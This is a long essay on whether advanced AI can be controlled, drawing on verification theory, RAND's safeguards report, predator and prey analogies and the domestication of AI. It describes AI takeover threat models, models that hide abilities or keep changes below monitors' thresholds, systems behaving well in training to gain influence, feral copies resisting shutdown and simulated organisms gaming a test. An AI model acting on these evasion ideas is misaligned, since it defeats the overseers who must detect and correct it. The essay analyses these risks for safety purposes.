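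Current AI is a poor starting point for building systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre accepts that people could in principle build such systems, but points out that developers do not build AI that way. GPT-4's developers, for example, trained it only to generate text accurately, and it acquired many abilities they had neither predicted nor intended.

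### Finite machines and machines that change

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory has only 2^*M* possible states. Without outside input, it must either stop within 2^*M* steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Watching it for that many steps therefore shows whether it stops. But even 1,000 bytes of memory allow about 10^2,408 states, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Melo and colleagues add that the checking computer must be bigger than the one it checks, so the biggest computer will always be unchecked.

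Melo and colleagues propose designing the system so that it must reach a final state within a limited number of steps, with 2^80 as a rough ceiling, and has only about 32 final states for specialists to examine. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^80 steps would take two weeks. A language model with a cap on the length of its answer already stops every time. An agent, which runs such a model in a loop, may never stop unless someone also limits the loop. Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of stopping makes other properties checkable but does not make the system aligned. The guarantee also covers only the system itself, so an agent could stop on schedule after starting another program somewhere else.

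Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite hardware does not help with a system that rewrites itself. Controllers can in principle check one fixed finite machine, though it may take impossibly long. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general method for certifying every finite machine the system might become. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Using a second AI to check the first only postpones the problem, because an auditor able to check a fully general AI would itself be fully general and need checking.

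These results bear directly on whether a safeguard can last, but they too concern arbitrary systems and arbitrary modifications. Controllers can block every modification that arrives without a proof that it meets the specification and leave the current version running, so they don't have to predict whether the next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita treats each such scheme as a sacrifice of some generality, speed or exactness, so the disagreement with Melo and colleagues is largely about how much sacrifice is acceptable. Even a billion modifications would add no risk from that source if the proofs were sound and the specification right, but every later version could inherit a mistake in the specification.

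### Safeguards that rest on limits

Undecidability limits what controllers can know, but mathematics and physics also limit what the AI can do. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 report for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater asked whether people could build defences on the AI's limits. They borrowed their method from security engineering. Engineers first write a threat model, a precise account of what the attacker can do, and then look for primitives, basic components whose strength comes from mathematics or physics. They combine the primitives into protocols and adopt practices that keep the system usable. Vermeer and Heitzenrater looked for primitives in computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

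In one worked example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. AIvan grows more capable at each stage, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer of protection each time. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment against electromagnetic signals and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message.

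The pad differs in kind from an ordinary cipher, which is secure only because breaking it takes too much work. Trying every 256-bit key at 10^18 keys a second would take more than 10^51 years, so raw speed is not the danger, but a superintelligence might find a mathematical shortcut. With a one-time pad there is no shortcut to find. The same scrambled text becomes "open the box" under one key and "keep it shut" under another, and every key is equally likely. In symbols, the probability of a message *m* given the scrambled text *c* is the same as it was before anyone saw the text:

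*P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*)

No mind, however intelligent, can therefore learn anything from the scrambled text except the message's length. This holds only if the key is truly random and Alice and Bob use it only once and keep it secret. The proof doesn't protect the message if AIvan can read the key where they store it or persuade Bob to read the message aloud.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater recognise that an AI could bypass the protocol by persuading people, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. Controllers can make success less likely by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret among them. As with other layers of defence, adding people helps much less if the same argument or threat would work on all of them.

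RAND concludes that safeguards based on these limits might "deny, delay, and expose" malicious actions by a superintelligence, though perfect containment may never exist. The aim is to make an attack harder to carry out and easier to detect, so that people have time to respond. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this conclusion a hypothesis that needs formal work and testing.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the report, welcomes the project but considers the safeguards inadequate. It quotes RAND's suggestion that "many existing safeguards against people accessing information might be sufficient" and replies that humans have already defeated several of them. The Stuxnet computer worm, for instance, crossed an air gap. This is consistent with the physics, since the worm could travel on portable drives that people carried in, but it shows that a physical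 limit protects an installation only if its staff leave no other way around it. Ensuring that is an ordinary engineering problem, of the kind Heidy Khlaaf says AI companies neglect. The commentary also objects that rechecking every defence could take years, while AI might improve much faster.

A greater difficulty is that RAND wants to protect far more than Alice and Bob's one secret. Its larger aim is to protect American critical and digital infrastructure from an AI that may already be at large, and the commentary lists food, water, vehicles and weapons among the things such an AI could sabotage or turn against people. According to the commentary, the approach would also have a large benefit if it worked, because defences around the targets would hold against any AI, including one that a hostile state had built or a careless user had downloaded, whereas a box protects people only from the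 system inside it.

Information theory can also help contain an AI. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Ten such answers have only 1,024 possible combinations. If the controllers decided in advance how to respond to each combination, they could review all 1,024 responses, and the AI could only choose among them. With 100 answers there would be about 10^30 combinations, far too many to review. The guarantee therefore holds only if the AI conveys very little information and the controllers stick to the responses they reviewed.

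Limits on prediction offer less protection. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos would limit what even a mind with unlimited cognitive ability could predict if it were still subject to physical law. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. But a commenter on the forum copy pointed out that a planner can choose plans that do not depend on things it cannot predict. For example, a pilot can land in turbulence without forecasting every gust.

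Results about computational limits also need careful interpretation. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that results in complexity theory mostly concern exact methods that must solve every instance of a problem, and argues that they reveal nothing practical about how capable an AI could be. CSER raises the same objection to the containment theorem, but here it applies to people who hope that computational limits will restrain AI. An AI that cannot find the perfect plan for every situation may still find a good enough plan for the one it is in. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. Cryptography is a partial exception, because the defenders choose the problem and can pick one they expect to be hard almost every time.

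RAND's most durable safeguards are therefore its narrowest. A one-time pad does not weaken as AI improves, so it adds nothing to the yearly risk, though the risk from the people and equipment around it may still rise.

### Is control impossible?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put effort into solving it, but AI safety researchers have assumed that control is possible without a proof or even a rigorous argument. Yampolskiy asks whether humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. People can control simple programs, and can fully verify one that plays noughts and crosses. Full obedience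 would not be enough for safe control, because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a self-driving car that obeyed "stop the car" literally might stop in the fast lane.

Yampolskiy concludes that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not enough because "there is no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible. Elsewhere he is less certain, writing that some kinds of control may work in some situations and that nobody currently knows "with any degree of confidence" whether the problem is solvable.

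Yampolskiy also quotes one of the best replies, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI. The claim that safe AI is theoretically impossible covers every possible design for a mind, including designs nobody has thought of, so one counterexample would refute it. Undecidability cannot support such a broad claim, because it still allows proofs about particular systems. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and most of the evidence about superintelligence is of the second kind.

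The remark about partial safety also conflates an outcome with its probability. Humanity cannot be partly extinct, but a 1% chance of extinction is very different from a 50% chance. Even permanent protection allows some risk each year, provided that risk falls quickly enough for the total to stay bounded. To show that permanent control is impossible, Yampolskiy would need to show that the risk from a self-improving system cannot fall that fast, which the lack of a perfect test does not establish.

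None of these replies shows that anyone can control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky lists heavier-than-air flight, nuclear energy and travel to the Moon as feats that people might have wrongly called impossible, but engineers could fail at each of these and try again. Yampolskiy expects only one chance at the hardest version of the control problem. On that view, the builders should have to show that control is possible before they start. Some people conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence until they do.

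## Living with predators: the owl, the tiger cub and wildlife management

People have protected themselves and their livestock from dangerous animals for thousands of years without proving anything about how those animals will behave. Writers on AI have drawn on this experience for some of their best-known analogies, which compare AI to an owl among sparrows, a tiger cub in someone's home, or a human in a world of gorillas. All of these analogies support caution, but they rest on different assumptions.

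### The owl, the tiger cub and the gorilla

In Bostrom's *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, which opens *Superintelligence*, a flock wants an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes sending scouts to find an abandoned owlet or an egg. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus answers that taming an owl sounds extremely difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to search. The two or three sparrows who stay behind to work on taming soon find it as hard as Pastus feared, especially with no owl to practise on, and the story ends before the others return.

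The fable is about the order in which people tackle problems. The flock puts off the harder problem, taming the owl, until it is urgent, and almost everyone joins the search for an egg. Bostrom assumes that an owl raised by sparrows will still be dangerous to them unless someone has learned how to tame it, and that the flock may not have time to learn once the egg arrives. The second assumption is questionable because an owlet is weak for a while and the flock could experiment on it. AI developers are now in that position, with far more capable systems to study than anyone had when Bostrom published the fable in 2014. Their experiments will help if methods that work on an owlet also work on an adult owl, but the possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that they will. Work done before there is an owl may also be useful. Turing proved, before anyone had built a general-purpose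 computer, that the halting problem has no general solution.

Hinton uses a tiger cub to make a simpler point, that a young animal's harmlessness is a poor guide to how the adult will behave. In April 2025 he told CBS that people are like the owner of a very cute cub, who should worry unless they can be "very sure that it's not gonna want to kill you" when it grows up. He said this was the best way to understand the danger "emotionally", as Nolan (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". He was still using the comparison in September 2026, in an interview reported in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026).

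An owner knows what a tiger cub will become because people have watched many tigers grow up, but nobody has seen a fully developed AI. A tiger also kills by instinct, whereas Hinton worries about harm that an AI plans. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's concern that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", which is another case of instrumental convergence.

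In another respect, the tiger comparison is too mild, because a tiger's advantage over people is physical, which is why zoos can hold adult tigers. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) makes a similar point in response to some AI researchers who had cited horses' superhuman strength as a reason not to worry about superhuman AI. Strength does not equip an animal to take over the world. By November 2026 Hinton was also speaking of "alien beings", as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. That comparison does not suggest a merely physical advantage, but it cannot draw on what people know about tigers.

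Russell compares humans facing superhuman AI to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago, "by pure chance", as Campanella (2024) puts it in *Which AI Risks Matter?*. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. One species can take control of another's future without being hostile to it, and machines could do the same to humans.

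Russell uses a similar example to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even on some tasks designed for humans, but they too survive only because people allow it. An AI could likewise gain power over people without being better at everything.

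The gorilla problem rests on the assumption that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, finds this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of human power comes from culture and technology built up over generations, so a machine somewhat cleverer than a person would not automatically dominate people. But an AI would not start from nothing, because developers train it on a large share of what people have written and it can use existing technology.

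### How people manage predators

For a long time, people usually dealt with large predators by getting rid of them. *Livestock Protection Dogs in the 21st Century* (Gehring, VerCauteren and Landry, 2010) notes that large carnivores disappeared from Europe and North America and later recovered. Governments still kill predators in large numbers. In 2013, the US Department of Agriculture killed more than 75,000 coyotes, 320 grey wolves and 345 cougars (van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues, 2018, *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection*). Farmers also build fences, shut their herds in at night, keep guardian dogs and hang up deterrents such as fladry, a line of flags that wolves are reluctant to cross. Some governments compensate farmers for the animals they lose. Compensation doesn't stop predators from attacking livestock, but it may make people more willing to live with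 them.

Few researchers have tested these methods well. In *Predator control should not be a shot in the dark*, Treves, Krofel and McManus (2016) found only twelve tests on working farms in Europe and North America that had a proper comparison and no evident bias. Killing predators reduced losses in two of seven tests, made no difference in three, and was followed by higher losses in the other two. Non-lethal methods reduced losses in four of five tests and did not increase them in the fifth.

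These are small numbers. If the six successes were spread at random among the twelve tests, non-lethal methods would get at least four of them about one time in eight. The quality of the evidence also differed, because the only two tests that assigned treatments at random were of non-lethal methods. Van Eeden and colleagues, including Treves, add that one test was later dropped because its methods could not support a strong conclusion.

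Studies show that killing predators can fail to protect livestock. Slovenia culled about a quarter of its wolves each year, and an 11-year study found no effect on livestock losses. Killing a male lynx saved 13 lambs and killing a female saved two, but this came to less than one lamb per farmer across all the flocks in a lynx's range. Coyotes often breed faster after people kill some of them. In the northern Rocky Mountains, losses within a wolf pack's territory fell significantly after people killed the whole pack, but not after they killed only a few wolves. Survivors of a partial cull may scatter to other farms. *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock may protect one farm but harm neighbors* (Santiago-Avila, Cornman and Treves, 2018) raises this concern. Elbroch and Treves (2023) list further studies in which killing carnivores seemed to raise the risk to the remaining livestock,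 but they accept that critics can fault the studies' designs.

In *Rancher-reported efficacy of lethal and non-lethal livestock predation mitigation strategies*, however, ranchers generally rated lethal methods as the most effective against foxes and coyotes. They may know things about their own land that the tests missed, but a rancher who shoots a coyote cannot know how many lambs would have died otherwise. Van Eeden and colleagues compare such judgements to the placebo effect in medicine, where patients feel better simply because they have had a treatment.

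One of the two randomised tests studied guardian dogs. In *Utility of livestock-protection dogs for deterring wildlife from cattle farms*, Gehring, VerCauteren and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned six of nine beef farms in northern Michigan to receive dogs and kept the other three for comparison. Each of the six got a pair of Great Pyrenees puppies, raised among calves so that they would bond with cattle rather than people. The researchers cleared and sifted strips of soil around every pasture and counted the tracks leading in. Once the dogs were at work, visits by wolves and coyotes fell to zero on the farms with dogs and rose slightly on the others.

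This is strong evidence that the dogs kept predators out, but the study covered only nine small farms and counted visits rather than dead cattle. The dogs once took an hour to notice a deer hidden by trees in a pasture. When a dog began roaming, the researchers fitted it with a shock collar to keep it in. According to *The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications*, an earlier review found that guardian dogs cut losses by anywhere from 11% to 100%. A long-term French study that Treves and colleagues examined concluded that combining at least five dogs with night enclosures would prevent virtually all wolf attacks on sheep, but that neither measure would do so alone.

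Van Eeden and colleagues combined the findings of four reviews that together had screened more than 27,000 candidate studies. Only 114 studies met the standards of at least one review, and none met the standards of all four. The reviews still agreed that guardian animals, enclosures and fladry work. One of the four, *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* (Eklund, López-Bao and colleagues, 2017), found no published evaluation of electric fences meant to deter carnivores, though farmers use them widely. Metzler, Marker and colleagues (2026) note in *A global review of Livestock Guardian Donkeys (LGDks)* that guardian animals are widely used but that rigorous tests are still lacking.

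### What the farmer has and the controllers would lose

All these methods depend on people being able to out-think the animal, observe it, and try again after a failure. Fladry works because a wolf does not understand that it can walk between the flags. The test that found fladry effective against wolves found no effect on coyotes. *Gold-standard experiments to deter predators from attacking farm animals*, a 2024 review, reports confidence in lights as a deterrent only where predators have not already grown used to human lights or where farmers also use a daytime deterrent. Even a modest ability to learn can therefore weaken a deterrent. A superintelligence could work out what a deterrent was for before meeting it, and might find a way past it that its builders had not thought of. Carlsmith expects such a system's planning to be alien and opaque to humans, which would make it hard to predict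 its behaviour well enough to be safe.

The Michigan researchers could trust their strips of soil because wolves do not avoid them to make the dogs look effective. Carlsmith points out that aeroplanes and nuclear plants may be dangerous but never try to appear safer than they are, whereas a sufficiently sophisticated AI might. In some ways an AI is much easier to observe than a wolf, because developers can record every calculation it makes, copy it, and run the same copy thousands of times in different situations. But they can only partly interpret what they record.

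When an experiment in wildlife management fails, a farmer usually loses some livestock. People were wrong about culling for decades, and researchers could still run the trials that corrected them. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI with an engineered virus, which is harder to contain the further it spreads. A building that held a virus able to kill nearly everyone would have to withstand even a nuclear attack, a standard people apply to almost nothing. After an AI takeover, researchers could not run a second trial, and compensation would be meaningless.

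Controllers would not lose these advantages all at once. They still have them, more or less, with today's models, whose break-ins in 2026 were discovered and led developers to fix their sandboxes. The order in which the advantages disappear matters because if an AI learned to hide its abilities before it could overpower anyone, the controllers would think they could still recover from mistakes when they no longer could.

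Wolves are about as clever as they were a century ago, so a fence that held last year will probably hold this year if someone maintains it. Farmers' methods improve while the predator barely changes, so people can keep the yearly risk low for a long time. With AI, the predator improves faster than the people guarding against it. Exterminating predators protects livestock for longer than fencing does, but extermination has no direct equivalent for a technology that people could rebuild.

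### Humans as prey

If humans would be less capable than AI, prey animals may be a better model for them than farmers. Prey survive alongside faster or stronger hunters, and some of their defences have plausible counterparts in AI safety.

Many animals flee from the smell or appearance of particular predators, and also from a sudden movement or looming shape without identifying it. This general alarm protects them from predators they have never met. People could likewise watch for anything far outside past experience, both in what AI systems do and in how people behave, since a system might act by persuading them. Monitors could track statistics on public beliefs, habits and economic activity, and call for a pause when nobody could explain a change.

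An alarm this general would often be wrong. If monitors followed a thousand statistics and each gave a false alarm only once in a thousand days, there would still be about one false alarm a day. A bird can tolerate false alarms because it loses only a few seconds of feeding when it flees from a shadow, but pausing AI systems across an economy would be so expensive that people would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The alarm would also sound most often when society was changing quickly, as it would be if AI were advancing fast. Unlike a rattlesnake, an AI trained on published research might have learned what the monitors measured and could keep every change below their threshold, so a general alarm is more useful against a clumsy system than a patient one.

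Group warning has a better record in nature. When a black-capped chickadee, a small North American songbird, spots a threat, it calls to tell the flock what kind of predator is near and what the predator is doing. Several birds may then mob the intruder together. The registry of containment failures that the 420 scientists proposed in October 2026 would similarly let AI developers learn from one company's break-in before suffering their own. It would depend on companies reporting honestly, which they have commercial reasons to avoid, and on somebody being able to act on the warnings. Mobbing works while the flock is strong enough to drive the predator off, so shared warnings would be most valuable before any AI system was stronger than everyone who might oppose it.

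Some predators resemble harmless species until they strike. A species threatened by such mimics should check what an animal is made of as well as how it behaves, and be suspicious of strangers that behave exactly like friends. For AI, this would mean examining a model's internal workings and comparing them with those of systems people already trust.

Behaviour can mislead even without intelligence behind it. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication,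 so some of them passed.

Looking inside the AI model is therefore the most promising of the three defences. Humans are better placed to do this than any prey animal because they have a complete copy of the model, but they understand only some of what they find in it. Unfamiliarity is also a poor sign of danger when the next system is a larger version of one that people already trust.

Prey species also survive in a way that humanity could not accept. A hawk that catches one chickadee leaves the rest of the flock alive, and the survivors' young inherit whatever helped their parents escape. Natural selection produced the alarm call through an enormous number of deaths, a process of trial and error that only a large population can survive. An AI takeover would affect all of humanity at once. Prey defences also evolved against other animals, and they did not save the many species that humans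 have wiped out.

### Raising an owl or designing one

People build AI, unlike an owl or a tiger cub, so it might be tame from the start. Carlsmith considers this the more important weakness in the comparison with other apes, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they create and empower AI systems. Russell observes that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say". Hinton's hope that an AI could care for people as a mother cares for her baby also depends on people being able to shape it.

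This is a good reply to anyone who treats the gorillas' fate as a forecast of humanity's, because the gorillas' ancestors did not plan or choose what humans would be like. The reply is weaker against the sparrow fable, because Scronkfinkle never denies that an owl can be tamed and only wants the flock to learn how before it brings one home.

The strength of this reply depends on how precisely developers can choose a system's aims. They decide its general design, its size, how to train it and how to score its behaviour, but the resulting system is still in many respects a black box. Carlsmith notes that many different aims would give a system a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour leads to deployment and so to more influence. Far fewer aims include behaving well for its own sake. Selecting for good behaviour might therefore mostly produce systems that behave well in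 order to gain influence. But the systems that score best might be the ones that care about what the scoring is meant to measure. Developers might also learn to detect the others by searching for inputs that expose bad aims or by reading aims from a system's internal states.

Carlsmith had found the main flaw in the gorilla argument but still worried that the power to shape AI would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. These are rough personal estimates, as Carlsmith stresses in the report.

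Russell argues that giving a machine the right objectives would also solve the gorilla problem, because the machine would never come into conflict with people. Fences and alarms would then be a second line of defence against mistakes. But each new generation of AI gets its aims from a fresh round of training, unlike wolf cubs, which grow up to be much like their parents. People would have to get the objectives right every time, or get them right once in a system that could keep its successors safe.

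## Domestication: breeding AI systems to be tame

Over thousands of years, the descendants of some wolves became dogs, even though the people who lived with them knew nothing about genes or brains. Animals that tolerated people left more young around them than animals that did not, so tameness increased over generations. AI developers also produce many versions of a system and keep the ones they like. If that amounts to domestication, people may already have a safety method that has worked on dangerous animals.

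*What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines domestication as a process in which two species evolve together and one "controls the fitness of another" to gain resources or services from it. Fitness here means success in leaving offspring. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers leafcutter ants, which grow a fungus for food. The domesticated species can still be dangerous, as bulls are. Today's AI is not alive but otherwise fits the definition fairly well, because developers decide which systems to copy, sell and retire, and they profit from the result.

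### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to repeat the early stages of domestication with silver foxes. He had noticed that very different domestic mammals share features that their wild relatives lack, such as floppy ears, white patches and curled tails. He suspected that selection for tameness had produced all these features. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment, which Trut's group continued after Belyaev died in 1985.

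Belyaev began with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. The staff then sorted the foxes into classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the staff had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. In later years the staff bred only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that any tameness would be genetic.

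The elite, the tamest class of foxes, made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the elite share at 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the 20th, and 70% to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes.

A standard formula from animal breeding helps to explain the speed. If the chosen parents exceed the average by *S*, and a share *k* of the variation is genetic, the next generation gains

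*R* = *kS*

Trut's group put *k* at about 35% for the foxes' defensive reaction to people. If tameness follows a bell curve, parents from the top 5% of males and the top 20% of females are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than the population, so each generation gains 35% of that, or about 0.6 standard deviations. After ten generations at that rate, the average fox would be as tame as the tamest of a billion foxes from the founders' generation. The real gain was probably smaller, because selection reduces variation, but strong selection on a partly genetic trait clearly works fast.

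Selecting foxes for tameness also changed other traits. White patches appeared between the eighth and tenth generations, then floppy ears and rolled tails, and after 15 to 20 generations some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws. Stress hormones in the blood fell to slightly more than half the level of a control group after 12 generations, and had halved again by about the 30th. Belyaev thought that the genes governing hormones and the timing of development affect both body and behaviour, so selecting for tameness would inevitably change many other traits.

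Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute this part of the story in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, holding a farm fox, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. Canadian breeders already had foxes with white patches and floppy ears. Trut had written plainly that the founders were farm foxes and tamer than wild ones, but many retellings, including the Scientific American headline, call them wild.

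Lord and colleagues also collected figures on how common the traits were:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The critics found no report of whether these differences were statistically significant, and no data showing that the tamer animals were the ones with the traits. Chance could have produced large differences in such a small breeding population. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* adds that selected and unselected farm foxes have similar skulls, and that both differ much more from wild foxes than from each other. A response, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the critics'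 criteria are so strict that they exclude features most domestic animals share.

The foxes' behaviour did change, despite the criticism, though the change was less remarkable than the legend. Belyaev strengthened a tendency that some farm foxes already had. His institute had less success with wild river otters. Only eight of 50 contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up. AI developers start with something closer to the farm foxes than to the otters. A language model trained on human writing has already learned how obliging people talk, as well as how liars and bullies talk, and developers can then strengthen its tendency to talk like the obliging ones.

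### Natural selection or breeding?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to push AI the other way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Together they are enough for natural selection to occur:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.
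3. Offspring tend to inherit whatever made their parents more or less successful.

AI development meets all three conditions. There are many AI systems, the market prefers some to others, and developers carry the features of successful systems into the next ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI to outcompete those that hold back. He also expects the most effective agents to tend to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking", and to "follow weak moral constraints". Evolution also produces altruism, but mainly towards relatives and partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that humans would be either to an AI that surpassed them in every kind of thinking.

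In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Cocker spaniels meet the conditions too, but people often kill a dog that attacks them or stop it from breeding, and that kind of selection favors meekness. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits spread. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI undergoes it, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

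Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian process, offspring inherit from one or two parents, small random changes accumulate, and success depends on an environment with no plan. AI engineers, by contrast, copy ideas from rival companies, redesign systems from scratch and can partly foresee the effects of a change. They also decide what counts as success, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference.

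Domesticated AI is not safe by definition, as they point out. Its safety depends on what the breeders want. An army that selected the AI systems best at killing would be domesticating them in the technical sense, much as breeders produced the American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes attacks its owner.

One objection is that ruthless markets will make breeders want the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers and regulators can see a crash and punish the airline for it, even if they know nothing about engines. Customers can select against an AI that is rude or makes mistakes, but not against a disposition that has never shown itself, so this kind of market pressure works best on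 the faults least relevant to keeping humanity safe.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that go feral, as farm animals do when they escape and breed on their own. If unsupervised copies competed for computing time and money, and passed on their differences to later copies, selection would favour traits that helped them survive, which could include resisting shutdown. They add that an AI clever enough to plan its own evolution might avoid blind selection, but people would still have lost their say over the selection criteria.

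### Can the breeders stay in control?

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They find the comparison with domestication much less reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them.

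Farmers have usually selected for traits such as milk production, fur colour or the size of a corn stalk, which don't affect their ability to stay in control. Müller and colleagues argue that developers, by selecting AI for cognitive capacity, are selecting for "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these computers now far outplay every human but are no harder to control than before. He argues that greater intelligence alone does not produce a desire to dominate.

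The chess example is good evidence that an AI can be highly capable without being ambitious, but weak evidence about control, because skill at chess doesn't help an AI against the people who own the computer, while skill at software, planning and persuasion does. Müller and colleagues need only claim that a cleverer AI would be harder for its breeders to stop than its less capable ancestors were if it ever wanted to escape, not that it will want to.

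Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify models that developers have released for download. A company may select for docility, and a platform may later select for whatever keeps people engaged or slips past filters. Boudry answers that people have always bred animals this way. Thousands of breeders, many of them hardly aware that they were selecting, produced the different kinds of dog, and dogs did not converge on one type because the breeders wanted different things. Selecting an AI for its usefulness in fraud is still breeding, even though the breeder's intentions are bad.

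Variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will turn out badly in the same way, but more likely that at least one will turn out badly. If a thousand developers each independently had a 0.1% chance of producing a system that went on to copy itself uncontrollably, the chance of at least one such system would be about 63%. Careless dog breeders cause only local harm, because a vicious dog can hurt only the people it can reach. Safety from software that can spread depends on the most careless developer, because a single system could cause harm far from where it was made.

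The third objection is about what happens after an escape. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control over evolving AI to select for the ability to evade it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million copies of a feral program are running and a removal tool deletes 99.9% of them. A second pass will delete nearly all of the thousand survivors if they escaped by luck. But if they survived because of a difference that their copies inherit, and their number doubles every day, there will be a million again in ten days, and the tool will not work on them.

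Boudry accepts this argument, and even thinks it plausible that AI will go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, but rejects the idea that this would mean the end of the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades, and neither side has won. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Boudry expects that "docile, well-aligned AIs" would hunt down the feral ones. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, so AI bred to be docile might stay fairly docile after escaping.

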